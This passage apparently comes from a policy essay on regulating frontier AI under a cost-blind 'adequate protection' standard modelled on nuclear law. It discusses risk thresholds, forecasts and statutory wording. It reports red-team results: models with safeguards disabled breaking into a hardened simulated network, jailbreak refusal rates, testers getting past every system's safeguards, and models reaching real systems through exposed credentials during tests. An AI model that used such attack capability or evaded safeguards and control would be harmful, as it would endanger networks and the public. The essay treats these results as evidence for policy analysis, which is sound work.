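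The EPA applies two tests to pesticides. It weighs a pesticide's benefits to farmers against most of its risks, but residues in food must meet the "reasonable certainty" test regardless of those benefits. In 2021 an appeals court ordered the EPA to stop asking for more studies of the insecticide chlorpyrifos and either find the residues safe or forbid them. The agency forbade them on all food, but in 2023 another court overturned that decision because the EPA's own scientists had identified eleven crops on which the insecticide might be safe to use. Congress could similarly set two tests for AI, ignoring costs and benefits for catastrophic risks and weighing them for ordinary harms such as bad advice or copied homework.

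### Harms that nobody can compensate

The case for a minimum safety standard for AI that ignores costs rests on three claims: some harms cannot be compensated, most forecasts of benefits come from developers, and an agency that has to weigh benefits will gradually start promoting the industry.

Weighing costs against benefits is easiest to defend when the people who gain could compensate the people who lose. A factory that floods a field can pay the farmer for the ruined crop. Nobody can compensate people who have died in an epidemic, and a large enough disaster would bankrupt the company that caused it long before it had paid the survivors. Many of the victims would never have used the model or agreed to the risk. Wrongly refusing a model is also easier to correct than wrongly approving one, because officials can approve the model a year later but cannot undo an epidemic.

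But delaying a model's release can also kill people, and nobody can compensate them either. A patient may die waiting for a drug that the model would have helped chemists find. A model that is good at finding software flaws could help hospitals repair their networks before criminals attack, so holding it back could weaken the country's defences. Judge Williams raised a similar concern in 1987 when he imagined a safety order that closed reactors during an energy shortage.

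Suppose a model would save 1,000 lives a month, and a regulator holds it back for six months to make it safer. During the delay, 6,000 people die whom the model would have saved. If only lives count, the delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of a disaster that would kill a million people by more than 0.6 percentage points. A delay would reduce the risk by that much for some models, but by far less for others.

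A safety test that ignores costs can still count a model's safety benefits. In the case about ozone limits, Justice Stephen Breyer, writing only for himself, argued that the EPA could weigh one health risk against another. Ozone near the ground causes breathing problems, but some people claimed that it also helped prevent skin cancer and cataracts. The appeals court had already told the agency to consider that claim. Breyer thought that a limit likely to do more harm to health than good could not be "requisite to protect the public health". An AI regulator could likewise ignore a model's revenue but consider the risk to hospitals that would go unprotected without it.

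A test that counts the lives a product might save needs a limit, because richer countries tend to be healthier and a developer could describe almost any profitable product as a way of saving lives. Justice Scalia rejected this argument for considering cost. He wrote that cost's link to health was too indirect, and could too easily cancel out the findings about pollution itself, for Congress to have included it without saying so. An AI regulator would similarly need to distinguish benefits that officials can inspect, such as a repaired hospital network, from the lives that general prosperity might save. Delay is therefore a good objection to a test that counts only the harm a release could do, but a much weaker one to a test that leaves out only money.

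### Who forecasts the benefits

Before a model's release, its developer knows more than anyone else about what it can do and who plans to buy it, so a regulator that had to estimate the benefits would depend heavily on the developer's forecast. The regulator would also depend on the developer for much of the evidence about danger, but outsiders can repeat a test of whether a model can help make a weapon. No comparable test shows in advance how much a general-purpose model will add to medicine or office work, or how much of that benefit people would have got from an older model.

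Companies' forecasts of what safety will cost have a similar weakness. Breyer recalled that when Congress was considering a 90% cut in car pollution in 1970, a senator warned that the requirement could put the car industry out of business. Manufacturers then developed the catalytic converter, which greatly reduced pollution without the economic catastrophe some had feared. Breyer chose a favorable example, and not every such requirement turns out so well. But he was right that when the law expects engineers to invent something, nobody can know what it will cost, and that arguments about the cost can cause long delays.

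Drug regulation is the best example of a regulator weighing benefits without having to take the company's word for them. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States has to prove in clinical trials that it works, and the Food and Drug Administration weighs the trial results against the drug's risks. The comparison with AI is limited, though. A trial measures the effect of one drug on one disease, whereas a general-purpose model may have thousands of uses. Most of a drug's risks also fall on the patients it might help, and each of them can refuse it, but people could not opt out of an epidemic started with a model's help.

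The government can also find out, without relying on the developer, what other models are available. If a foreign company sells a model with the same abilities, or has released one that anyone can download and run, refusing an American model may give up its benefits without removing the danger. Nuclear law offers little help here because closing a reactor near Detroit ends that reactor's danger to the city, whatever other countries build. With an open model released abroad, someone in Detroit can misuse it the next day.

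How much risk a regulator avoids by refusing a model depends on how soon an equally dangerous one will appear anyway. Suppose a model would add a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe each year, and an equally dangerous open model will appear in six months. Refusing the first model avoids only half a year of that risk, or about a 1 in 2,000 chance of catastrophe. If the open model will take five years to appear, refusal avoids ten times as much risk, and the delay gives people time to prepare vaccines or repair software.

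A regulator that ignores costs and benefits could still consider how much danger a release adds to what is already available, because that is a question about danger. But if each developer can defend its model by pointing to the others, officials may approve a series of models that each add little danger, which would lower the required level of safety to that of the least careful company. A developer also cannot use this argument for the first model with a dangerous ability, which is the model for which a minimum safety standard matters most.

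A wish to stay ahead of a rival country is a different kind of reason to allow a model, since it does not make the model less dangerous. Under the old law on hazardous air pollutants, the EPA set the limits, but the President could exempt a plant if no technology existed to meet them and national security required the plant to operate. Under a similar arrangement for AI, the President could decide that the country needed a dangerous model without the safety agency having to declare it safe.

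### Whether weighing benefits becomes promotion

An agency that must weigh benefits will have to learn how to estimate them, mostly from the industry. It will also have to answer to Congress for the benefits it prevents. Its officials may come to see promoting the industry's growth as part of their job, as many at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) did. Longstreth and colleagues quote an AEC commissioner who feared in 1955 that atomic energy would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

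Nearly seventy years later, the U.S. Congress (2024) expressed a similar fear in the ADVANCE Act, a law to speed up nuclear licensing. The act gave the NRC a year to update its mission statement to include regulating efficiently and in a way that "does not unnecessarily limit" the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society. The new statement had to remain consistent with the Atomic Energy Act, including the duty to provide "reasonable assurance of adequate protection". An earlier bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Atomic Energy Advancement Act* (2024), would have gone further by having the NRC avoid unnecessarily limiting nuclear energy's potential "to improve the general welfare", a phrase the final law omits.

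The NRC's old mission statement, quoted in the law firm Pillsbury's summary of the Act, began with licensing and regulation and listed reasonable assurance of adequate protection as their first purpose. The statement adopted in January 2025 no longer includes the words "adequate protection". Under it, the agency protects the public "by enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology, "for the benefit of society and the environment".

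They are still in the statute, however. The NRC's *About the ADVANCE Act* describes the Act as maintaining the agency's core safety and security mission. This seems legally right, because a precaution that adequate protection requires is necessary and so cannot "unnecessarily limit" anything. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists told Utility Dive that the phrase could give the industry and its allies "even more ammunition" against the regulator. He may also be right, since an NRC engineer who suspects that a plant needs a better valve, but cannot yet prove it, now has to expect the owner to call the valve an unnecessary limit.

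Other parts of the Act may influence the staff more than the mission statement does. The chairman may pay an employee up to $25,000 for exceptional performance, and Congress's first example of such performance is "leading a project team in a timely and efficient licensing review". The list also covers resolving new regulatory problems and improving the agency's oversight, and the chairman may add other achievements, but it does not mention finding a dangerous flaw in a design. The NRC is supposed to decide within 25 months whether to license some reactors of familiar design on existing nuclear sites. If it misses a deadline by 90 days, it must explain the delay to Congress, but it does not have to send a similar report when it approves something too quickly.

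This supports the claim that an agency works differently once Congress mentions benefits. It is weaker evidence against a balancing test, because the Act does not tell the NRC to weigh benefits in deciding whether a reactor is safe enough. It is also too soon to know whether plants will be any less safe. And an agency can favour its industry without being told to consider benefits. According to Longstreth and colleagues, the presidential commission on Three Mile Island found in 1979 that "some of the old AEC promotional philosophy" survived in important NRC offices, more than four years after Congress had given the job of promoting nuclear power to another agency.

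The Act can also be used to argue for counting benefits. It passed with overwhelming support from both parties, largely because many people thought that an agency concerned only with safety had become too slow. Executive Order 14300 went further in the same direction a year later. Perhaps a mandate that ignores benefits eventually provokes a reaction, and its supporters would do better to let the agency weigh some benefits from the start. But the NRC's mandate lasted for almost half a century, and when Congress did react, it changed the mission statement, the deadlines and the bonuses but kept the required level of safety, a fixed minimum that a balancing test would not have provided.

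### What most people would accept

Roughly 40,000 people die on American roads each year, but hardly anyone wants to ban cars, because they are useful. A regulator that considered only the deaths might forbid something most people would accept. The same could happen with AI if the public would tolerate a small risk of catastrophe in return for cheaper medicine and less tedious work.

Judges have partly answered this objection by reading the word "safe" to allow familiar risks such as those of driving. Breyer pointed out that people call football equipment safe even though it leaves a risk they would never accept in drinking water, and he thought the EPA could consider how much of a particular risk the public ordinarily tolerates. That tolerance surely depends on what people get in return, so the usefulness of driving in general helps determine how much danger on the roads counts as safe,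 but faulty brakes are unacceptable however useful the particular car is.

Adequate protection can work the same way. Congress decided in 1954 that it wanted nuclear power, and it did not demand zero risk. But the AEC later refused to count the public's need for a particular plant's electricity as a reason to treat that plant as safer. The government made a similar argument for its workplace limits in the U.S. Supreme Court's cotton dust case, saying that Congress had already balanced costs and benefits when it wrote the law. For AI, Congress could decide in general how much catastrophic risk the country should accept in return for the technology, and forbid the regulator to reopen the question for each new model.

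This answer is less convincing for AI than for cars or football. People have lived with traffic for over a century, and their habits show what risks they will accept. They have no such experience with a technology that might kill millions. An official would have to guess what risk the public would accept from a frontier model, and could as easily guess too low as too high. Congress could change the law if it disagreed, as it did for asbestos, but that change took 25 years.

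### One model and two tests

Suppose a company wants to release a model that does office work. Over two years it would save businesses $250 billion more than existing models would. There is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody will use it to start an epidemic that kills 10 million Americans, an expected loss of 10,000 lives. The NRC has used a value of $9 million per life in its calculations, which would put the expected harm at $90 billion.

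If the auditor calculates it this way, the model comfortably passes the benefit test in the U.S. House of Representatives bill. A cost-blind regulator would ignore the $250 billion and consider only the danger. The average American's risk of dying in the epidemic would be about 1 in 68,000 a year, about thirty times the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident that the NRC's safety goals allow for the average person living within a mile of a reactor. Those goals are stricter than the legal minimum, so exceeding them does not by itself show that protection is inadequate. But it is hard to imagine an official describing a 1 in 1,000 chance of 10 million deaths as adequate protection.

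Now suppose the company could add a filter that cut the chance of an epidemic to 1 in 100,000 but made the model less useful, reducing its benefits by $20 billion. The average risk would fall to about 1 in 6.8 million a year, which is within the safety goal, and a cost-blind regulator might well approve the model. The filter would be worth adding on economic grounds alone, since it would prevent $89 billion of expected harm for $20 billion, but the benefit test would not require it because the model had already passed. If no such filter existed, a cost-blind refusal would cost the country a net $160 billion on these figures. Whether a cost-blind floor is worth having therefore depends a good deal on how often developers can fix a model once they have to.

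A cost-benefit test can be stricter than a cost-blind one. For example, a model that writes dialogue for video games might have a 1 in 10 million chance of causing an epidemic that kills 10 million people. The expected loss is one life, valued at $9 million. If the model's dialogue is only slightly better than its rivals' and the improvement is worth $5 million, the model fails the cost-benefit test. A cost-blind regulator would let the company sell it, because it adds almost nothing to anyone's risk.

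The example is hardest when the first model's benefits are lives instead of money. If the model would save 40,000 patients by speeding up drug research, and no filter could make it safer, refusing it would lead to four times as many deaths as it prevented. A regulator who could count only the dangers of AI would still have to refuse it. A regulator who could weigh health benefits against health risks, as Breyer would have allowed, might approve it, but only after asking where the figure of 40,000 came from, which would probably be the company. The regulator could test the figure by first letting a few closely supervised laboratories use the model and counting the drugs they found.

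## Applying adequate protection to AI without numerical thresholds

The regulator in that example knew that the model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting an epidemic. No real regulator would have such a figure, and adequate protection sets no limit to compare it with. A sceptic can turn these two gaps into an argument against using the standard for AI:

1. A legal standard must sort cases predictably, so that companies can tell in advance what the law will allow.
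2. Adequate protection cannot do this for AI models unless someone attaches numbers to it.
3. Nobody can yet give credible numbers for the risks of AI.
4. Adequate protection is therefore unworkable for AI.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, so a defender of the standard has to show that at least one of them is false or overstated.

### How predictable a standard has to be

Predictability matters most when people have to act first and find out afterwards whether they broke the law. American courts strike down criminal statutes that are too vague for an ordinary person to follow. A company that needs a licence asks before it acts, so if it misjudges the standard, it loses time and money but does not face criminal punishment. Those losses can still be large, as they have been for reactor developers. A licensing standard should at least result in similar treatment for similar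 models and make clear what sort of evidence developers need.

A safety standard can exclude some products without setting a numerical threshold. *Certified Safe* recounts how an American company sold a new liquid form of a drug for throat infections in 1937, after its laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance but not the toxicity. The product contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe. The law set no acceptable death rate, but any sensible reading of it would have kept this drug off the market, because the company had no evidence about whether it was toxic.

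*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that governments start mainly with broad principles, watch closely how developers apply them, and add specific rules as knowledge grows. This advice assumes, among other things, that developers can handle legal uncertainty, which is probably true of the few companies rich enough to train frontier models. It also assumes that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. If regulators also lacked the expertise to judge those practices, a principle would in effect leave developers to judge themselves.

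### Whether numbers would sort the cases

The AEC and the NRC licensed reactors for about two decades without a risk figure, which shows that a safety standard can operate without one. But reactor owners could predict many decisions from the detailed rules and past cases that had built up under the standard, and AI has few of either. The nuclear example is therefore a much weaker reply to the objection that a standard needs either numbers or a body of rules and precedents.

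A numerical limit would not help much in the meantime. Suppose the law allowed a model to add at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year. The developer's analyst estimates 1 in 100,000, and the regulator's estimates 1 in 1,000. Whether the model complies depends on which analyst the regulator believes, and the company could not have predicted that from the limit. Someone who thinks AI risk has no credible numbers therefore can't ask for a numerical limit instead. To be consistent, they would have to argue that the law should regulate only how companies test their models and what they disclose, much as the state laws do, and not how dangerous the models are. That view is respectable, but it is an objection to every AI safety standard, numerical or not.

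Somebody would also have to choose the limit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reviews the limits that other industries use. Many regulators accept the same risk of death for any one person, 1 in a million a year, but they disagree far more about accidents that kill many people at once. The acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million, in British limits on transporting dangerous substances, to 1 in 100 billion, in Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels. These industries have long accident records, yet their limits differ by a factor of 100,000.

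### Why AI risk is hard to estimate

Aviation's numerical safety threshold is credible because engineers can measure the failure rates of an aircraft's parts. In the United States, failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers calculate an aircraft's expected rate of such failures from the rates for its parts, rather than by testing it for a billion hours.

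Nobody can put a reliable number on the risk from a frontier model. As Koessler and colleagues explain, there are few past incidents to count, and even experts poorly understand how models work and why they fail. An estimate also needs information that is split between developers, who know what a model can do and how customers use it, and governments, which know more about who might want to misuse it and where society is vulnerable.

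Unlike pumps and valves, people who misuse a model adapt, and their numbers can change quickly. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that software makers had been issuing security fixes at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers exploited only familiar weaknesses, with tools that gave them no new capability. They combined widely available hacking software, originally written for security testing, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. Tests of the best models' abilities would not have predicted when attacks would rise.

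The record of AI failures is limited where it exists at all. Martin reports that over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. These near misses show what can go wrong, but there are too few of them to calculate how often a catastrophe will happen, and the models involved will soon be out of date. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level hacking exercises used by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). When AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview about a year later, the model completed them 73% of the time.

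Shared causes of failure make the statistics even less informative. A utility that runs 1,000 pumps for a year gets 1,000 roughly independent records. A developer may run a million copies of a model, but the copies are identical, so a trick that defeats one defeats them all. A year without trouble across a million copies may only mean that nobody has found such a trick yet.

Analysts can break the problem into smaller questions, as nuclear engineers do. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors how much a model would help with each of five steps in a biological attack, from the initial idea to the release. This makes it harder for a company to steer the estimate towards the answer it wants. But multiplying the estimates also multiplies their errors. If each of the five could be half or double the true value, the product could be anywhere from 1/32 of the true value to 32 times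 it. Independent errors partly cancel, so the typical error would be closer to a factor of five, but assessors who share a mistaken belief about the model will all err in the same direction, and their errors won't cancel.

### What forecasters estimate

In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament on threats to humanity, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually accurate record on earlier questions, put it at 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to close the gap.

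In 2025 the same institute published a narrower survey of experts in biosecurity and biology. The median expert estimated a 0.3% annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI models could match a team of top virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. It fell to 0.4% if governments also required screening of synthetic DNA orders and developers added stronger safeguards.

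The survey is more useful to a regulator than the tournament because it ties the risk to an ability that testers can check and estimates how much the precautions would help. It also gives regulators reason to be cautious about forecasts, because most of the experts expected models to reach that level after 2030, but one had apparently reached it by the time the institute published the survey. The experts' estimates of the danger may be better, but nobody can check them in the same way unless the harm occurs.

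### The nuclear safety goal applied to a catastrophe

Whether a wide range of estimates matters depends on where the limit is. The NRC's safety goal for prompt deaths allows the average person living within a mile of a reactor a risk of 5 in 10 million a year. Suppose that a catastrophe has a yearly probability p and kills a fraction f of the population. An average person's yearly risk of dying in it is then p × f, so the goal would require:

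p × f ≤ 5 in 10 million

If the catastrophe kills everyone (f = 1), its annual probability must not exceed 1 in 2 million. If it kills a tenth of the population, the limit rises to 1 in 200,000.

Both figures from the 2022 tournament are far above this limit. Spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100, 0.38% is about 1 in 20,000 a year, roughly 100 times the limit, and 3% is almost 800 times the limit. The two groups' estimates differed by a factor of eight, but using either one would have led to the same result. A rough estimate can settle a case only when the risk is nowhere near the limit. These forecasts also covered all AI over most of a century, while a regulator would have to decide about one company's next model.

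Operating experience could not show that a model met the goal either. By the same arithmetic that applies to test runs, 95% confidence would require about 6 million years of operation without a catastrophe.

Among other things, the figure also doesn't account for how many people die at once. Among 340 million Americans, a risk of 5 in 10 million each comes to 170 expected deaths a year. The goal would therefore allow a yearly 1 in 2 million chance that everyone dies. It would also allow three attacks every year that kill 56 people each, although any one of them would be large enough to count as a catastrophe under the state laws. The increase in the biosecurity survey, from 0.3% to 1.5%, could also meet the goal. Among 8 billion people, an extra 1.2% yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 adds about 1.5 in 10 million to the average person's risk, less than a third of what the goal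 permits. The NRC could use an average per person because few people live within a mile of a reactor, whereas a frontier model could endanger the whole population.

A limit on individual risk also does not count the people who would never be born if humanity went extinct. It leaves out injuries, economic collapse, and a permanent loss of control over AI that left people alive. The limit applies to one plant at a time, and if it were applied to one AI model at a time, 20 models that each just met it would together carry a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of killing everyone. The NRC's goals also exclude sabotage, while deliberate misuse is one of the main dangers of AI.

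A stricter limit on large accidents would account for the number of deaths, but it produces absurd figures at this scale. If officials started from the British figure of 1 in a million a year for 1,000 deaths and lowered it in proportion as the number of deaths rose, an event that killed 8 billion people would have to happen less than once in 8 trillion years, several hundred times the age of the universe. That limit is four million times stricter than the one derived from the nuclear goal, although both extend limits that regulators already use. Congress would have no good way to choose between them, and no developer could show that it met either.

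### What can stand in for a number

Officials could instead judge a model by what they can observe. The most developed substitute is a capability threshold, a level of ability at which set safeguards become mandatory. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues recommended that companies decide how much risk is acceptable and use that to help set capability thresholds. They recommended that companies then rely mainly on these thresholds, because testing a model's abilities is much easier than estimating its risk. They thought risk limits should play a more direct part if the estimates became more reliable. They also noted that companies had mostly asked whether an ability could cause a disaster, and had paid less attention to how likely this was.

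A hypothetical example shows how a risk limit could become a capability threshold. Suppose ten groups a year try to make a biological weapon, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster. The total risk is about 1 in 10,000 a year. If officials will accept at most another 1 in 10,000, a model may at most double each group's chance. Suppose also that only 20% of groups succeed at one laboratory step. A model that raised that rate to 40% would double the chance of disaster, so 40% becomes the threshold. Testers can measure the success rate with volunteers and harmless materials, but the threshold depends on a guess about how many groups are trying. If there are 100, the existing risk is 1 in 1,000, so the permitted increase is only a tenth of the existing risk and the threshold drops to 22%.

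Companies also write capability thresholds without numbers. OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened (well-defended) critical systems without human help. It also gives that rating if the model can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Words such as "many" and "hardened" leave room for argument, but testers can at least build a hardened target and test the model against it.

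Regulators can also require particular safeguards. Nuclear law already does this for terrorism, a danger that adapts. The NRC specifies the kind of attack a plant must be able to resist, and it does not need to know how likely an attack is. An AI regulator could similarly describe an attacker, say three skilled people with a month and $100,000, and require a model's safeguards to hold against testers with those resources. Officials would still have to choose the attacker, but they could draw on intelligence about real ones, and developers would know what their safeguards had to withstand.

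A single safeguard will seldom be enough. OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of tests that tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. At those rates, at least one of five independent attempts would succeed 36% of the time with Astra and 93% of the time with Sol. Real attackers also learn from each refusal. OpenAI therefore relies on defence in depth, adding monitoring across conversations and stricter refusals for accounts it considers high-risk.

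Officials could also consider only how much danger a model adds to that of existing tools. Koessler and colleagues generally favour this for dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, but they note that nobody has settled what to compare a model with. The baseline could be a world without AI, the developer's previous model, or competitors' current products. It also changes as available models improve. On AISI's narrower hacking exercises, for example, the openly available model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it.

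A floor that may not be lowered, like the one Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed, requires officials only to judge which of two levels of protection is higher, not to measure either. Software companies routinely make this kind of comparison with regression tests, which check that a new version has not brought back an old fault. OpenAI uses them to check that Astra resists the tricks that testers found in earlier rounds. A list of known tricks only grows, so it makes a workable floor. But a developer that keeps the same safeguards does not necessarily keep the same level of protection. If a model gets much better at hacking and still refuses 91.5% of dangerous requests, the requests that get through will do more harm than before.

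### GPT-6.2 Astra and the Zero Energy network

One test result shows how much these substitutes would help a regulator. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated company network, without human help. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. Zero Energy has stronger defences, and its builders did not deliberately add a way to break in.

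The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separate groups of Windows systems, for corporate work, management and research, along with encrypted or signed internal traffic and automatic protection on individual machines. AISI built the network with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design. Each model started with a computer connected to the network but no login for the Windows systems. It had to recover the scrambled form of the main administrator's password for the research systems, which would give it control of them. AISI told the models the objective but nothing about how to reach it.

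*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on the test, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months building the test network, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

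GPT-6 Astra broke into the Zero Energy network in all 12 completed runs, which shows with 95% confidence that it succeeds there at least 78% of the time. These runs do not show what share of other networks it could break into, because AISI tested it on only one. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test the model on 226 challenges that used real systems, which gives some evidence of how it performs on more varied targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 challenges and failed the other 140, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

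Most of the test's other limits made the attack easier. Nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms. AISI had switched off a set of Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the last few months of security updates. An unintended router configuration fault also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, though real networks have configuration faults too. But better tools, a bigger budget or a human guiding the model could have improved the results, and AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

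AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, which is the most important limitation of the results for a regulator. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect the models' performance with the safeguards on, as they are for the public.

| Substitute for a number | What a regulator could find | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
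| Capability threshold | The model can break into a hardened network without help | How it would do against defenders who respond |
| Required safeguards | Nothing from this test | Whether the safeguards would stop a determined attacker |
| Defence in depth | The model's inability to attack is no longer a layer of protection | Whether one trick would defeat several of the remaining layers |
| Comparison with existing tools | The model is far more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, and faster and cheaper than GPT-6 Astra | Which of the two is the right comparison |
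| A floor that may not fall | Safeguards that were enough for GPT-5.6 Sol may now give less protection | How much stronger they would have to be |

The finding about capability is well supported. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical when it launched the model in November, and AISI said its results support that rating for both Astra models. So OpenAI could no longer argue that the model was safe because it couldn't attack a well-defended network. OpenAI's case would have to rest on the safeguards and the company's computer security.

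A regulator could not tell from AISI's result how likely a catastrophe was. Control of one research company's computers falls far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and AISI did not test the further steps. The result also does not show how many people would try such an attack or how many important networks are weaker than this one. The NCSC's response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), is surely right that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations", but it gives no figure for the change.

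Much can depend on which existing tool officials compare a new model with, though the choice looks technical and doesn't change the danger to the public. If they compared GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, they would find a new and dangerous ability. If they compared it with GPT-6 Astra, they would find that customers could already use a model that does the same thing for $429, and that the new model mainly makes it cheaper.

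Under adequate protection, a regulator with only AISI's result would still have to refuse a general release, even without finding that the model was dangerous. The applicant has to show that the public is protected, and a test with the safeguards off can't show that the safeguards work. The regulator might approve a narrower use, such as giving the model to vetted security teams under supervision. If the law instead made the government prove an imminent catastrophe, the model would probably stay on sale on the same evidence.

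Besides AISI's result, OpenAI would submit its refusal rates, details of its monitoring and the results of its own attacks on the safeguards. The regulator would have to decide whether all this was enough, and two competent officials could disagree. One might think that several layers of protection and quick responses to misuse make a disaster unlikely. The other might point out that, as of December 2025, AISI had got past the safeguards of every system it had tested.

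### Where the disagreement remains

Even a sceptic who no longer demands numbers can reasonably object that the standard gives officials too little guidance on capable models whose developers have some evidence about their safeguards. The standard works for models too weak to do much harm and for capable models whose developers have no such evidence. For the models in between, which may soon be most new frontier models, it requires only that protection be adequate. A cautious regulator might refuse a model that a successor, appointed by a president who wanted faster growth, would approve. Precedents would help less than in nuclear regulation because frontier models become obsolete so quickly.

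The best reply to the sceptic's complaint about discretion is that companies already exercise it. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies decide how much risk is acceptable whenever they release a model, though they seldom say so. They have no clearer standard than a regulator would, they know less about potential attackers, and they profit from approving a release. The complaint applies to them at least as strongly, and nobody can appeal against their decisions.

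But precedents may last longer than the sceptic expects if they concern evidence rather than particular models. A decision that GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards were adequate would soon be out of date, but a decision that a developer can't rely on safeguards it has tested only against its own staff would apply to every later model, as would one about which earlier models a developer may use for comparison. Developers could therefore learn fairly quickly what kind of evidence they need. It would take much longer to settle how good the results must be, and until then the sceptic would be right that a company with a capable model and decent safeguards could not predict whether those safeguards would be found adequate.

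## Wording a safety-only mandate for frontier AI

Congress could settle some of these disputes in advance in the statute's wording. The clauses below are illustrations unless attributed to a named law or bill. They set up an imaginary regulator, the Agency, which must approve a frontier model before the developer may use or release it.

The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) is a useful comparison. It would have created an office in the Department of Commerce with the power to prohibit a model's deployment. Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced the bill in December 2024, and it expired when that Congress ended two weeks later.

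### The agency's purpose

Congress could write the purpose clause in at least three ways:

- "The Agency's only purpose is to protect the public from the dangers of frontier models."
- "The Agency shall protect the public from the dangers of frontier models and support American leadership in AI."
- "The Agency shall protect the public from the dangers of frontier models without unnecessarily limiting their benefits."

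The mandate's wording affects the grounds on which a court can overturn the Agency's decisions. As Mark and Scher explain, judges can set aside a rule as arbitrary if the agency ignored an important aspect of the problem or relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider. If the clause mentions American leadership, a developer can challenge a refusal by arguing that the Agency gave leadership too little thought. Opponents can challenge an approval that relied on leadership if protection is the only purpose. The clause about unnecessary limits, which resembles the NRC's instructions under the ADVANCE Act, would mostly lead to disputes over whether particular safeguards were necessary.

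The Romney bill gave its office four purposes, all concerned with risk or with carrying out the act. But its opening section also said the government should ensure that the American industry can keep an advantage over foreign adversaries, and a company's lawyers would have quoted that line. The office would also have belonged to a department whose job includes promoting American business. A safety-only purpose has little effect if an official with a duty to promote the industry can direct the regulator, so the statute should add that no such official may direct the Agency's safety findings.

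### Whom and what the law protects

The Atomic Energy Act protects "the health and safety of the public". For AI, Congress could keep that phrase or choose something narrower:

- "the health and safety of the public"
- "national security, against chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks"
- "people anywhere, against large-scale death, serious injury or loss of essential services, whether someone misuses a model or the model acts outside human control"

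The phrase "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public" works in nuclear law because a reactor endangers health in only a few ways. A chatbot can affect health by giving bad medical advice or encouraging a lonely teenager's delusions, so the Agency might spend its first years on those problems. They are serious, but they call for different experts and perhaps a different test.

The national security wording follows the Romney bill, which also barred the office from requiring tests for any other risk. Under this wording, a model that disabled a power grid might still count as a cyber risk, but one that evaded its developer's control without hacking anything would not. The longest wording covers models that evade control and also protects people abroad, whereas the Romney bill applied only to models accessible to users in the United States.

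ARI would let the regulator add new kinds of risk to a list in the statute but not remove any. Congress could do the same by adding "and any other danger of similar severity that the Agency identifies by rule".

The statute also has to specify which activities need approval. The Romney bill defined deployment as giving anyone outside the company access to a model, including by publishing it openly. ARI's definition also includes the developer's own use. The difference matters most for a model that helps build its successor, because a company might use such a model for months before selling it. The phrase "use or release" covers both internal use and outside access. Adding "train" would require the Agency to judge a model before it exists, as the AEC did with the Fermi 1 reactor.

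### The required level of safety

Three candidates for the level are:

- "adequate protection"
- "no unreasonable risk"
- "risks that the developer has sufficiently mitigated"

When Congress borrows a phrase from an older law, judges often assume that it also adopts the meaning courts have given the phrase. Judges who assumed this would read "adequate protection" in an AI law according to the nuclear rulings, including the ban on considering cost. They would read "unreasonable risk" according to the 1991 asbestos ruling, unless Congress repeated the words it added in 2016 to exclude cost.

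The Romney bill's test was whether a model posed "insufficiently mitigated" risks. This wording draws attention to the developer's efforts, so a company that had used every known safeguard could argue that it had done enough, however dangerous the model remained.

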